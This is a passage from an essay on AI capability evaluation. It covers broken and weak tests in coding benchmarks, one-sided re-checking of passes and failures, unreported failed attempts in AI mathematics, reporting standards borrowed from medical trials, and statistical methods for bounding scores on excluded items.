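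OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorized content. Each reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. This shows that memorization is a problem for the benchmark, but not how many passes depended on it.

### What happens to a score when nobody checks the passes

Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Its score depends on what the evaluators do next:

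| Correction | Passes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| Remove the 51 faulty tasks that the model failed | 400 | 449 | 89.1% |
| Remove all 82 faulty tasks | 369 | 418 | 88.3% |
| Remove all 82, then check the remaining passes and find that one in ten is wrong | 332 | 418 | 79.4% |

Removing only the faulty failures adds nine points. In general, if evaluators remove a share f of the failures, a score of s becomes s/[1 − f(1 − s)], which is never lower than s and reaches 100% if they remove every failure. Removing the faulty tasks regardless of the result is fairer, but it makes little difference here. Checking passes on tasks that look sound changes the score much more. If a tenth of those passes are wrong, correcting them cancels the whole gain.

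The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, and the true share could be much lower. But evaluators who have checked only failures have no evidence about that share, so they can't tell whether 80% is too low or too high.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same, rather than publishing corrected scores for its models. This was a reasonable response to a benchmark with both failures caused by faulty tests and passes from memorised solutions. Comparisons with o3 on a version without the 82 tasks would need care, because o3 struggled with all of them. o3 would lose few passes from their removal, while another model might lose many. Removing those passes would be fair if the other model had memorised the solutions, but less clearly so if it had made a lucky but sensible guess about what the tests required.

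### SWE-Bench Pro and tests that are too weak

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The leading models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation.

The audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* aimed to ensure that failures reflect real limitations and that successes reflect complete solutions. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

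Some of the faults were familiar, such as tests that reject correct fixes. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review gave 4.1%. Weak tests are probably harder to discover because they produce an ordinary pass, whereas a test that is too strict fails sensible code, which gives people a reason to investigate. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so weak tests among the other 445 could have been missed.

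The published figures also show why removing only the broken tasks a model failed would not correct its score. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks and fails 144. If 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them, even if all its failures were on broken tasks. Its score on the 482 sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Narrowing that range would require matching the model's result on each task with the auditors' verdict.

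A model can pass a weak test with a complete fix, so somebody has to read the code to find out whether a particular pass was wrong. METR asked maintainers of some of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and reported in 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Maintainers also reject code that is badly written or ignores a project's conventions, so half is not the share of fixes that don't work. But the rejection rate is more useful to a company that wants code it can merge, and an audit of failures could not have measured it because these fixes had passed.

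Reading every answer takes a lot of work, and statistics can help to decide where to look. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for faulty questions using the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. Models that do well on a test as a whole should usually do better on each question, so if strong models fail a question and weak ones pass it, something may be wrong with it. The paper applied this idea to nine benchmarks, and at best 84% of the questions it flagged turned out to have clear faults.

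Their method doesn't depend on one model's failures, so it avoids the bias of an audit like the one based on o3. But it can't detect a question that every model passes because the grader accepts anything, since such a question produces no pattern to analyse.

Faulty questions matter most when scores are close to the maximum, because genuine failures are rare there. Truong and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score among the models they compared, but ranked second after other researchers revised the faulty questions.

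### TheoPhysEval

The physics benchmark *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a milder case. It gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web access.

Astra's score was initially lower because the researchers had marked it wrong on several more problems. They then went back to the experts who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each of these cases, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. After the final runs, the researchers also noticed that two questions left a convention unspecified, and they accepted the agents' choices.

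The paper's main text does not describe a similar review of answers that agreed with the experts' solutions. As the researchers present it, the re-check could therefore raise Astra's score but not lower it.

That is much less worrying here than it would be for a coding benchmark, where many incomplete fixes can pass the same weak test. The answers here are numbers that are hard to guess, and the experts' errors were in their own working. Astra would get undeserved credit only if it made a mistake that led to the same wrong number as the expert's. This could happen if both relied on an incorrect published formula, since many of the problems adapt the contributors' own papers, but it is unlikely to have happened often. Evaluators should check passes most carefully where a wrong answer can most easily get through.

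The re-check could have affected the comparison between models slightly more. If Astra's disagreements with the expert prompted the investigations, nobody would have examined a question on which both made the same mistake, and any other model that answered it correctly would still be marked wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 out of 50, so even one or two such questions would matter to the gap between the models.

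### Attempts that nobody reports

When a company or a hobbyist tries an AI system on an open mathematical problem and makes no progress, there is usually no record of the attempt, so auditors can't re-check it as they can a test item that a model failed.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) argues that unreported failures make most public evidence about AI in mathematics hard to interpret. People who announce successes also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the help that humans gave and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Without the number of attempts, someone who hears about ten solutions can't tell whether they came from 12 attempts or 1,000. Tao adds that the AI industry has a financial incentive to produce achievements it can quote. The bias can arise without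 bad faith, however, because few people would write up or read about a chatbot's failure to prove a conjecture.

In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem without saying how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made the same complaint.

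Failed attempts can make up most of the cost, as Adamczewski and Bloom found with GPT-6 Astra. After the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, they made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which raised the number of conjectures the model had settled from two to five. The cheapest successful attempt at each cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617, averaging about $317. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per conjecture settled. A report listing only those successes would have understated the cost by a factor of about 140. The gap may be smaller for OpenAI's ten results, because its problems may have been more tractable, but the $2,000 figure alone can't rule out one that large.

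Disclosure improved over the next two months. On 21 September, OpenAI announced that a new model had resolved more than 100 open problems (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). AGMAI, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group published its recommendations and also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI did not stop, but its October release gave the number of problems it had tried.

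### Success rates from 1% to 70%

Several groups have counted failures as well as successes. For example, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven did this for Erdős problems in a database that The Decoder described in January 2026, and Tsoukalas and colleagues did it in their run on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems.

For First Proof, mathematicians instead contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never posted online. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, entrants in the first round, in February, had a week to try ten problems, and the AI systems together solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). For the second round, the organisers ran four systems themselves, using models available in May, before the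 release of GPT-6 Astra. Thirty referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them.

Quanta also describes how Tao and three other mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by trial and error, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve beat the best known solution on 23, usually by a little, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight.

| Test | Successes | Where the problems came from | What counted as a success |
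|---|---|---|---|
| Database, January 2026 | 1–2% | Erdős problems that people had tried with AI | A solution |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 9 of 353 (2.5%) | All the Erdős statements then in a Lean library | A Lean proof of the statement, which might be one part or a variant of a problem |
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | 2 of 68 (3%) | Open problems that Bloom picked for interest and difficulty | A Lean proof in one attempt, for up to $300 |
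| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 5 of 68 (7%) | The same 68 | A Lean proof in any attempt |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 372 of about 4,000 (9%) | OpenAI's own list of open problems | A full or partial solution |
| AlphaEvolve | 23 of 67 (34%) | Problems the mathematicians chose | Any improvement on the best known solution |
| First Proof, second round | 7 of 10 | Contributors' solved but unpublished problems | A passing grade for at least one of four systems |

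The gap between 70% and 3% comes mainly from the choice of problems. First Proof's problems all had short known proofs, while mathematicians had spent decades on many of Bloom's 68 without finding a proof. First Proof's figure also combines the results of four systems, just as ARC-AGI-2's perfect human score combines those of a panel of people, so any one system may not have solved seven. Grading matters too. First Proof's referees could pass a solution that needed minor revisions, while a model with the right idea for one of Bloom's problems may be unable to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard theorem that the proof uses.

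Comparing the rates over time would be just as misleading. AI's success rate on Erdős problems seems to have risen only from 1–2% in January to 3% in August, but the January successes were mostly on easier problems, and Bloom set out to choose the hardest and most interesting ones. The list he chose from had also changed. An up-to-date list of open problems leaves out whatever earlier AI systems have solved, so it works as a trial-run filter. As models improve, the remaining problems get harder, and a better model can have a lower success rate.

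FrontierMath Erdős will also face this problem once somebody publishes a proof of one of its conjectures, because later models may learn the proof in training. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* suggests leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. That deals with memorisation, but if evaluators drop the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra has settled, its score on the other 63 is zero. A newer model that settled two of those 63 would seem far better, even if it would have failed on all five that Astra solved. Epoch AI points out that evaluators can still learn from the solved problems, since a new model that fails one of them is probably weaker in some way than the model that solved it.

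The best evidence of progress comes from giving different models the same problems at the same time. In the official run, GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. Each model had only one try at each conjecture, which is too few to rule out luck, but further attempts make luck a poor explanation for Astra's successes. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved the other in all four. The other models did not get the same number of tries, so how far behind they are is less certain.

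None of these rates applies to mathematics in general, but they can help answer narrower questions, such as what it might cost to solve another famous Erdős problem with GPT-6 Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, at $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two successes.

### Why the proofs still count

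A correct proof shows that AI can prove that theorem, even if its failures on other problems went unreported. The model that OpenAI announced in September had also resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. He (2026) argues in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that 2026 may be the most significant year in mathematics since Euclid. A critic could dispute that by questioning the theorems' importance or the proofs' correctness, but not by pointing to problems that AI failed to solve.

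An existence claim depends on what the proof establishes. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent resolved nine statements from seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. For two of the others, the agent settled some parts or a variant, and the original problem remains open. For the last, the answer depends on which definition of density Erdős had in mind. All the Lean proofs are correct, but saying that the agent solved nine open problems would overstate the result.

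People have to examine the proofs that a computer hasn't checked. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Like the coding audits, this re-check is one-sided, but in the opposite direction. Mathematicians look for mistakes in the announced proofs, and nobody looks for overlooked successes among the roughly 3,600 failures, so the count of 372 is more likely to fall than to rise. So far, losing three results has lowered the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

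Readers can't tell from a correct proof whether the model worked alone or a mathematician suggested the key step, so the claim that a model found a proof by itself needs further evidence. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, the models worked without human guidance in a setup that Epoch AI published, so readers can see what help the models had. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results. It also said that one of the most striking results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. Outsiders can check whether that theorem is true, but its inclusion among the 372 is little evidence of what the standard procedure can do.

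## What a report should disclose about its test items

When OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried in October, readers could calculate a success rate. To know what that rate applies to, they also need to know how OpenAI chose the problems. Medical researchers have guidelines for disclosing this kind of selection, and AI evaluators could adopt many of them.

### What medical guidelines ask for

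The FDA recommends that the protocol and report of an enriched trial give "the rationale for the design, the specific enrichment maneuvers, and their effects" on how to read the results. If only half of the people screened passed the entry test, researchers should say so and assess what response rate to expect in the whole population.

The FDA also wants a drug's label to describe how the trial selected its patients, because a doctor may see only the label. The label should show which groups of patients are known to benefit, which are known not to, and which nobody has studied. If a trial enrolled people who had already responded to the drug, the label should make clear that other patients may respond much less. The guidance is not legally binding, but the agency says it will try to ensure that labels don't overstate how likely a response is. Capability scores have no equivalent label, and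 the public usually sees them as a percentage next to the name of a benchmark.

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the main guideline for trial reports. It includes a flow diagram showing how many people the researchers assessed, how many they excluded and why, and how many they randomised to each group and analysed. Under CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of medical AI, researchers should report entry criteria for the input data as well as for the patients, because they may accept a patient and then reject a blurred photograph of the patient's eye. STARD-AI includes the same recommendation for studies of diagnostic accuracy. In the Thai eye clinics, the software rejected 21% of images, which a report with only patient criteria would not have shown.

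### How well researchers describe run-ins

The 2010 version of CONSORT does not mention run-ins, so people who drop out before randomisation can easily go missing from the diagram. Davies, Vrijens and colleagues (2025), in *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials*, checked how often this happens. They examined 34 drug trials in which people had to take enough of their pills during a run-in before they could be randomised:

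- Only 15 of the 34 trials reported how many people the run-in excluded. In those 15, it was 2,449 out of 8,333, or 29%.
- No trial reported how many people it had excluded for missing pills, although every trial had made pill-taking a condition of entry.
- Of the 12 flow diagrams that the reviewers found, seven mentioned the run-in.
- Eight trials had a written threshold, such as 80% of pills taken, but also let investigators use their own judgement.

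Earlier reviews found similar gaps. Davies and colleagues cite one by Laursen and colleagues, in which 52% of trials with a run-in reported how many participants were excluded, and one by Collister and colleagues, in which 67% of trials showed the run-in in their flow diagram. The 34 trials are a small sample, and drug companies sponsored all but one. The reviewers also left out trials that had not posted a full protocol, so reporting elsewhere may well be worse. Researchers who routinely draw flow diagrams still seem to omit, in many cases, a stage that the guideline doesn't name. AI evaluators should therefore name each stage instead of asking for "details of item selection".

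The same team then surveyed 49 specialists and wrote a guideline for run-ins, called MARMAR. *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence* (Davies, Vrijens and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to report how many people entered the run-in, how many they excluded and why, and whether the excluded people differed from the rest. In its sample wording, 371 people enter and 118 are excluded: 43 for missing pills, 31 for adverse events, 21 for not following procedures and 23 because they withdrew consent. Readers who want to know whether the drug is safe most need the count of 31, which they couldn't get from the total alone.

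MARMAR also tells researchers to set the threshold in advance and not to leave the decision to the investigator. They should also report the length of the run-in, because a short run-in sorts people badly. Someone who takes 80% of their pills in the long run could easily take 70% or 90% in a particular fortnight, since the standard error over two weeks is about 11 percentage points. A trial-run filter that relies on one run per item has the same weakness. However, MARMAR covers only pill-taking, and it came out in April 2026, too recently to know whether it improves reporting.

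### What AI standards ask for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary draft guide to running automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in July. The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, "acknowledge any excluded aspects" and plan in advance "what items to include". It also advises them to record each change they make to prompts or scoring rules after seeing early results, the reason for it and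 its effect on the score.

The network's guide covers one of the main item filters, warning that automated grading can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". It recommends comparing the automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample of answers. That sample would include passes as well as failures, so the re-check would not be one-sided.

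But the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks and planning a test does not include stating how many candidate items there were, how many were rejected, or whether the tested model helped to reject them. One reason is that the guide is for evaluators who use existing benchmarks and does not cover how to build one. It does advise them to look into how a benchmark was built, but they can report only what its builders disclosed.

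Two other standards address related problems. STREAM, published in 2025, sets out what AI developers should disclose about their evaluations when they release a model, starting with tests of chemical and biological abilities. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from the same year, helps people who build tests of AI agents check that each task requires the skill in question and that a pass means the agent did the task. Those checks would catch a coding task that depends on a function name nobody mentioned. But they assess the quality of the tasks in the benchmark, and those tasks could all be sound even if the builders had discarded most of the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

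The most demanding proposal, made in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, is to release "item content, test conditions, model responses, and item-level score statistics". The researchers behind the paper have built OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

In one of their examples, a set of simple deduction puzzles asks which animal a character is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, the groups matched the answers. In one group, the answer was "wolf" for 326 of 329 puzzles. Models may have been choosing the animal that people usually fear, without making the deduction. An overall score would not have shown this pattern. But the archive leaves out items that builders rejected before testing.

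### A protocol that fixes its exclusions in advance

One study plan goes further on exclusions than any of these standards. In *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Wang (2026) plan to test how the language of a question and the language a model reasons in affect the model's accuracy and running costs. The initial design has 240 problems, eight languages and three models, with 47,520 runs in the main experiment.

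The researchers will discard a run only if it duplicates another run, or if a technical fault occurred before the system began to process the request and was demonstrably unrelated to the language being tested. They may replace a run lost to such a fault once, and both records stay in the log. If the model runs out of time or memory, crashes, or gives an answer that the grader can't read, the run counts as a failure. The plan states that "a scientific outcome is never rerun for improvement".

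These rules matter because such failures are unlikely to be random. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and the same question takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Requests in languages that need more tokens are therefore more likely to hit a length or time limit. If the researchers dropped every run that hit a limit, they would make the models look better in the languages where this happens most often.

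Zhu and Wang also restrict how they choose problems. The tested models may not write, rank or select the templates that generate the problems. The final problems will depend on a random number that an outside source publishes only after the researchers have fixed their rules, so they can't generate several sets and keep a convenient one. In one part of the study, they keep cases that turn out to be ineligible in an "attrition ledger" and do not replace them. They also disclose that, before seeing any results, they swapped one candidate model for another because the first did not show its reasoning in a form they could measure.

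The study has no results yet, so there is no evidence that the researchers can keep to its strict rules. The plan is also too elaborate for most evaluators to copy in full, and it does not make the problems more representative. They come from a program that generates puzzles, so the results will apply to puzzles of that kind. Fixing exclusions in advance stops researchers from choosing items by their results, but they can still choose too narrow a range of items at the start.

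### A proposed disclosure list

The following list combines the medical and AI guidelines with remedies for the faults found in real benchmarks. It is a new synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. A report of a capability score should disclose:

1. The target population, described precisely enough for someone else to collect a sample of it.
2. The number of items at every stage, from the first candidates to the final score, with the reason for each loss.
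3. Who or what filtered the items, how many runs each decision relied on, and whether the tested model or a close relative took part.
4. Which exclusion rules the evaluators fixed before seeing any results, and which they added later.
5. How many passes and how many failures they re-checked, whether they used the same procedure for both, and how many of each they changed.
6. All attempts, including abandoned runs and the prompts, settings and model versions that did worse.
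7. The score on the selected items and the score on the full set, or a plain statement that nobody has measured the second.

Not every claim needs all seven points. If a developer claims only that a model proved a theorem, readers need only the proof and an account of any human help. A success rate needs all seven. The third and fifth matter most for a comparison between models, because a filter or a re-check based on one model's results can favour or handicap that model. The sixth matters most for a claim that a model *cannot* do something, because failure after two attempts is much weaker evidence than failure after 2,000.

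### From 2,000 requests to a headline score

Suppose evaluators want to know how often an AI agent can complete the spreadsheet jobs that office workers send to their company's help desk. They draw 2,000 of last year's requests at random and later leave some of them out of the benchmark. They run the agent on the excluded requests too, and people grade those results by hand. All the numbers are invented.

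| Stage | Who decided, and when | Removed | Left | Agent's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw requests at random | Evaluators, in advance | 0 | 2,000 | |
| Drop requests that nobody could complete, such as those with a missing file | Two reviewers, before any runs | 100 | 1,900 | Not scored |
| Drop requests with confidential data | The company, before any runs | 200 | 1,700 | 110 of the 200 removed (55%) |
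| Drop requests that a program can't grade | Evaluators, before any runs | 600 | 1,100 | 210 of the 600 removed (35%) |
| Drop unclear requests | Two reviewers, before any runs | 150 | 950 | 45 of the 150 removed (30%) |
| Drop requests on which the agent crashed in a trial run | Evaluators, after one run of the tested agent | 150 | 800 | 30 of the 150 removed, on a fresh run (20%) |
| Grade the rest by program | Automatic grader | 0 | 800 | 640 of the 800 left (80%) |
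| Re-check all 800 results | Two reviewers who did not know the program's verdicts | 0 | 800 | 624 of the 800 left (78%) |

In the last step, the reviewers found that 40 of the 640 answers marked as passes were wrong and 24 of the 160 marked as failures were right. If they had checked only the failures, the score would have risen to 83%.

The headline score is 78%, but the agent succeeded on 1,019 of the 1,900 requests that somebody could have completed, or 54%. Leaving out the other 100, which nobody could have completed, is fair unless the claim also covers whether the agent notices that a file is missing.

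Readers can use the table to calculate the figure that suits their purpose. A company whose staff will handle unclear requests can leave out that row, which gives 974 out of 1,750, or 56%. Someone comparing this agent with a rival should put back the 150 requests on which it crashed, because the evaluators removed them for this agent's sake and the rival might have handled them well. The agent scores 69% on the resulting 950 requests.

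The table does not cover attempts, so the report needs a sentence about them. For example, if the evaluators tried four prompts on 100 separate requests and used the best one for the main run, they should give the scores for all four. In an announcement with room for only one sentence, they could write that the agent completed 54% of feasible requests and 78% of the 800 in the benchmark.

### Objections to disclosure

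Disclosure takes time, and small teams have little to spare. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators already have the models' responses, so they only need to convert, check and upload them. It acknowledges that somebody must keep paying to store and maintain a shared archive. Common formats reduce the work. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a community database, EveryEvalEver, that already lists more than 22,000 model results, converted from 31 formats.

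Counting rejected items takes little work if builders do it as they go, because a script that drops an item can also log the reason. Reconstructing the counts a year later may be impossible. Scoring the rejected items takes more work, especially when people have to grade them, as with 600 of the requests in the example. Evaluators who can't grade them all can grade a random sample. If they can't do that either, they can say that the full score is unknown and limit their claim to the items they tested.

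A more serious worry is that published test items will end up in models' training data. This is a good reason to keep the items private, but builders can still publish the counts and exclusion rules, since a model can't learn any answers from knowing that reviewers dropped 150 unclear requests. For the items themselves, the item-level proposal suggests holding some back, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a delay. Builders could also publish a sample of the rejected items, which are not in the test. They should keep some of these private too, because somebody may later want to measure a full score using items that models haven't trained on.

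Some evaluators now keep all their test data secret. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports on a US government programme that grades models on its own data, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that models will not be exposed to the data in advance. This protects the test from memorisation, but outsiders can't inspect the items to judge whether the selection was reasonable, so they depend more on a published account of how the items were selected.

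Companies may object that their test items contain customers' data or trade secrets. Medical researchers face a similar constraint, and they publish flow diagrams without identifying any patients. In the spreadsheet example, the company could run the agent on the 200 confidential requests itself and publish only the result. Outsiders would have to trust that figure unless an auditor checked it under a confidentiality agreement. Zhu and Wang plan to keep models' raw reasoning private and publish structured measurements along with digests, which are short codes calculated from each file. If anyone alters a file, its code changes, so an auditor can later confirm that the private records are unaltered. Some companies may not want competitors to know how many attempts a success took. They can keep that number secret, but then readers have no reason to treat the success as typical.

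The objection is strongest for tests of dangerous abilities. Questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and so could a model's correct answers. Even a table of scores by topic might show attackers which steps a model can help with. The item-level proposal allows for such cases by limiting release to when it is "legally and ethically feasible". Developers can publish the total number of items, the reasons for exclusions and the number of attempts. They can give the questions, answers and detailed scores to a government institute or another trusted evaluator.

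Developers who withhold dangerous test items should still publish the totals. They can disclose how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, and whether they excluded any tasks on which it succeeded, without helping anyone build a weapon. The public needs this information when a developer announces that a model is safe to release because it failed a test of dangerous abilities.

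## Estimating performance on the inputs that were left out

Evaluators who disclose which inputs they excluded may still not know how the system would perform on them. But they can calculate bounds on its score for the full population, and they can estimate that score with more testing or stronger assumptions.

### Bounds that assume nothing

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant knows only that 60% of users' requests come with automatic checks, and that the assistant succeeds on 85% of those. On the other 40%, it might fail every time or succeed every time. Those two extremes give limits on the full-population score, p, in terms of the pass fraction, c, and the selected score, p₁:

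c·p₁ ≤ p ≤ c·p₁ + (1 − c)

The lower limit is 0.6 × 0.85, or 51%, and adding the missing 40% gives an upper limit of 91%. The range is 1 − c wide, whatever the score. If the 85% comes from a test of 400 requests, chance adds about two points of uncertainty at each end. A much longer test would remove most of that uncertainty but not narrow the 40-point range.

Statisticians use the same reasoning for people who don't answer a survey. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) treats sampling itself as a missing-data problem, since researchers know nothing about the outcomes of anyone outside the sample. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) points out that such bounds can be useful for comparisons even when they are wide.

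The actual score on the full set may not be near the middle of the range. AlphaGeometry solved 27 of the 33 olympiad problems its language could express, so its score on all 50 had to be between 54% and 88%. It was 54%, because AlphaGeometry could not attempt the other 17. GPT-4o's 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified implies a score between roughly 11% and 79% on the unfiltered benchmark, where it scored 16%.

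If evaluators are confident that the system does no better on the excluded inputs than on the ones they kept, they can lower the upper limit to the selected score, which narrows the coding assistant's range to between 51% and 85%. This assumption is reasonable for a filter that drops whatever the software cannot parse, but it would be wrong for ARCH-B, whose builders dropped the easy questions.

Comparisons between systems are harder to recover. In the translation example, system A led system B by five points on the 60% of sentences that A could parse. Without data on the rest, A's overall lead could be anything from −37 to +43 points. If a fraction c of the items pass the filter, a lead of d on those items guarantees an overall lead only if c·d is greater than 1 − c. For a five-point lead (d = 0.05), more than about 95% of the items would have to pass.

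### Testing a sample of the excluded inputs

If the evaluators still have the excluded inputs, they can test a random sample of them. Medical researchers use the same method, called double sampling, when they follow up some of the patients whose outcomes are missing, for example by phoning them or reading their charts. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) credits the term to Frangakis and Rubin (2001). Testing some of the excluded inputs serves much the same purpose as including some marker-negative patients in a drug trial.

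Let p₀ be the success rate in the sample of excluded inputs, n₀ the size of that sample, and n₁ the number of kept inputs tested. The estimate is c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀, and if both groups are random samples, its standard error is:

√[c²·p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + (1 − c)²·p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

Suppose the developer tests 100 of the requests that have no automatic checks, has people grade the results, and finds 20 successes. Combining these with the 400 tests of requests that have automatic checks gives an estimated overall success rate of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 59%. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 63%. This interval is less than eight points wide, compared with the 40-point range before the extra tests.

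Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the excluded requests. Even unlimited tests on the kept requests would reduce the standard error only to 1.6 points. If both kinds cost the same to test, the best split of 500 tests would be about 286 on kept requests and 214 on excluded ones, which would give a standard error of 1.7 points.

A smaller sample can be enough if the system fails every request in it. If the assistant failed all of 30 randomly chosen excluded requests, we could be 95% confident that it succeeds on less than 10% of such requests. Its overall score would then be at most about 55%, ignoring the sampling error in the 85%.

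The evaluators must sample the excluded requests at random. If they pick the ones that look easiest to grade, they filter the inputs a second time. The sample may also include requests that nobody can grade. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) warns of the same problem in medical records, where following up a patient doesn't always produce complete data. The evaluators can again use bounds to account for the missing grades. If 20 of the 100 sampled requests are successes, 70 are failures and 10 can't be graded, the overall estimate lies between 59% and 63%, before allowing for sampling error.

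The second round of data may also contain errors, such as patients misremembering their treatment. The paper suggests following up some patients whose data are already complete, to see how much the two sources disagree. Evaluators can likewise have the same people grade some requests that a program has already graded. Without this check, a gap between 85% and 20% could come partly from people grading more strictly than the program.

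### Weighting items by their chance of selection

Some filters make an input less likely to be selected without ruling it out. Evaluators who know each input's chance of selection can correct the score by weighting each tested input by one divided by that chance.

Suppose a company has 1,000 support requests, of which 800 are short and 200 long. To save money, evaluators test a random half of the short ones and a tenth of the long ones:

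| | All requests | Tested | Solved | Weight of each | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 400 | 360 (90%) | 2 | 720 |
| Long | 200 | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 368 (88%) | | 800 (80%) |

The raw score is 88% and the corrected score is 80%. The corrected score is less stable, because each of the 20 long requests now moves it by one percentage point.

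The method fails when some inputs had no chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for inputs that never appear in the sample. If the company also received 300 requests containing photographs and the evaluators excluded them all, the 80% would apply only to the 1,000 requests without photographs.

Much ordinary work is in this position. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, compares 29 benchmarks with a government list of the tasks that make up American jobs. It reports that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5%, and 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor counted only public AI agent benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so a full count would be higher. But at 5% coverage, if every task counted equally, a system that scored 50% on the covered tasks could score anywhere from about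 2% to 98% on the full list.

Trial-run filters cause a subtler version of the problem. If developers keep the items a model solved in one earlier run, each item's chance of selection is the model's chance of solving it. An item that the model solves once in 100 runs would need a weight of 100, and items that it never solves would be missing. The developers would also have to estimate each item's success probability, which takes many runs.

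### Predicting success from an item's features

When evaluators can't grade the answers to excluded inputs, they may still be able to predict the system's performance from the inputs themselves. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents one way to do this. It uses 18 rubrics to rate how much an item demands of a solver. The rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and two other sources of difficulty, including how unusual the item is. Ratings run from 0 to "5+". A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

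A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the items and trained a simple statistical model for each language model to predict its success on an item from the item's ratings. A system that is weak at logical reasoning, for instance, will probably fail an item that demands a lot of it, even if its knowledge is good.

They tested these predictions on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training:

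| Items to predict | How well the predictions separate successes from failures | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
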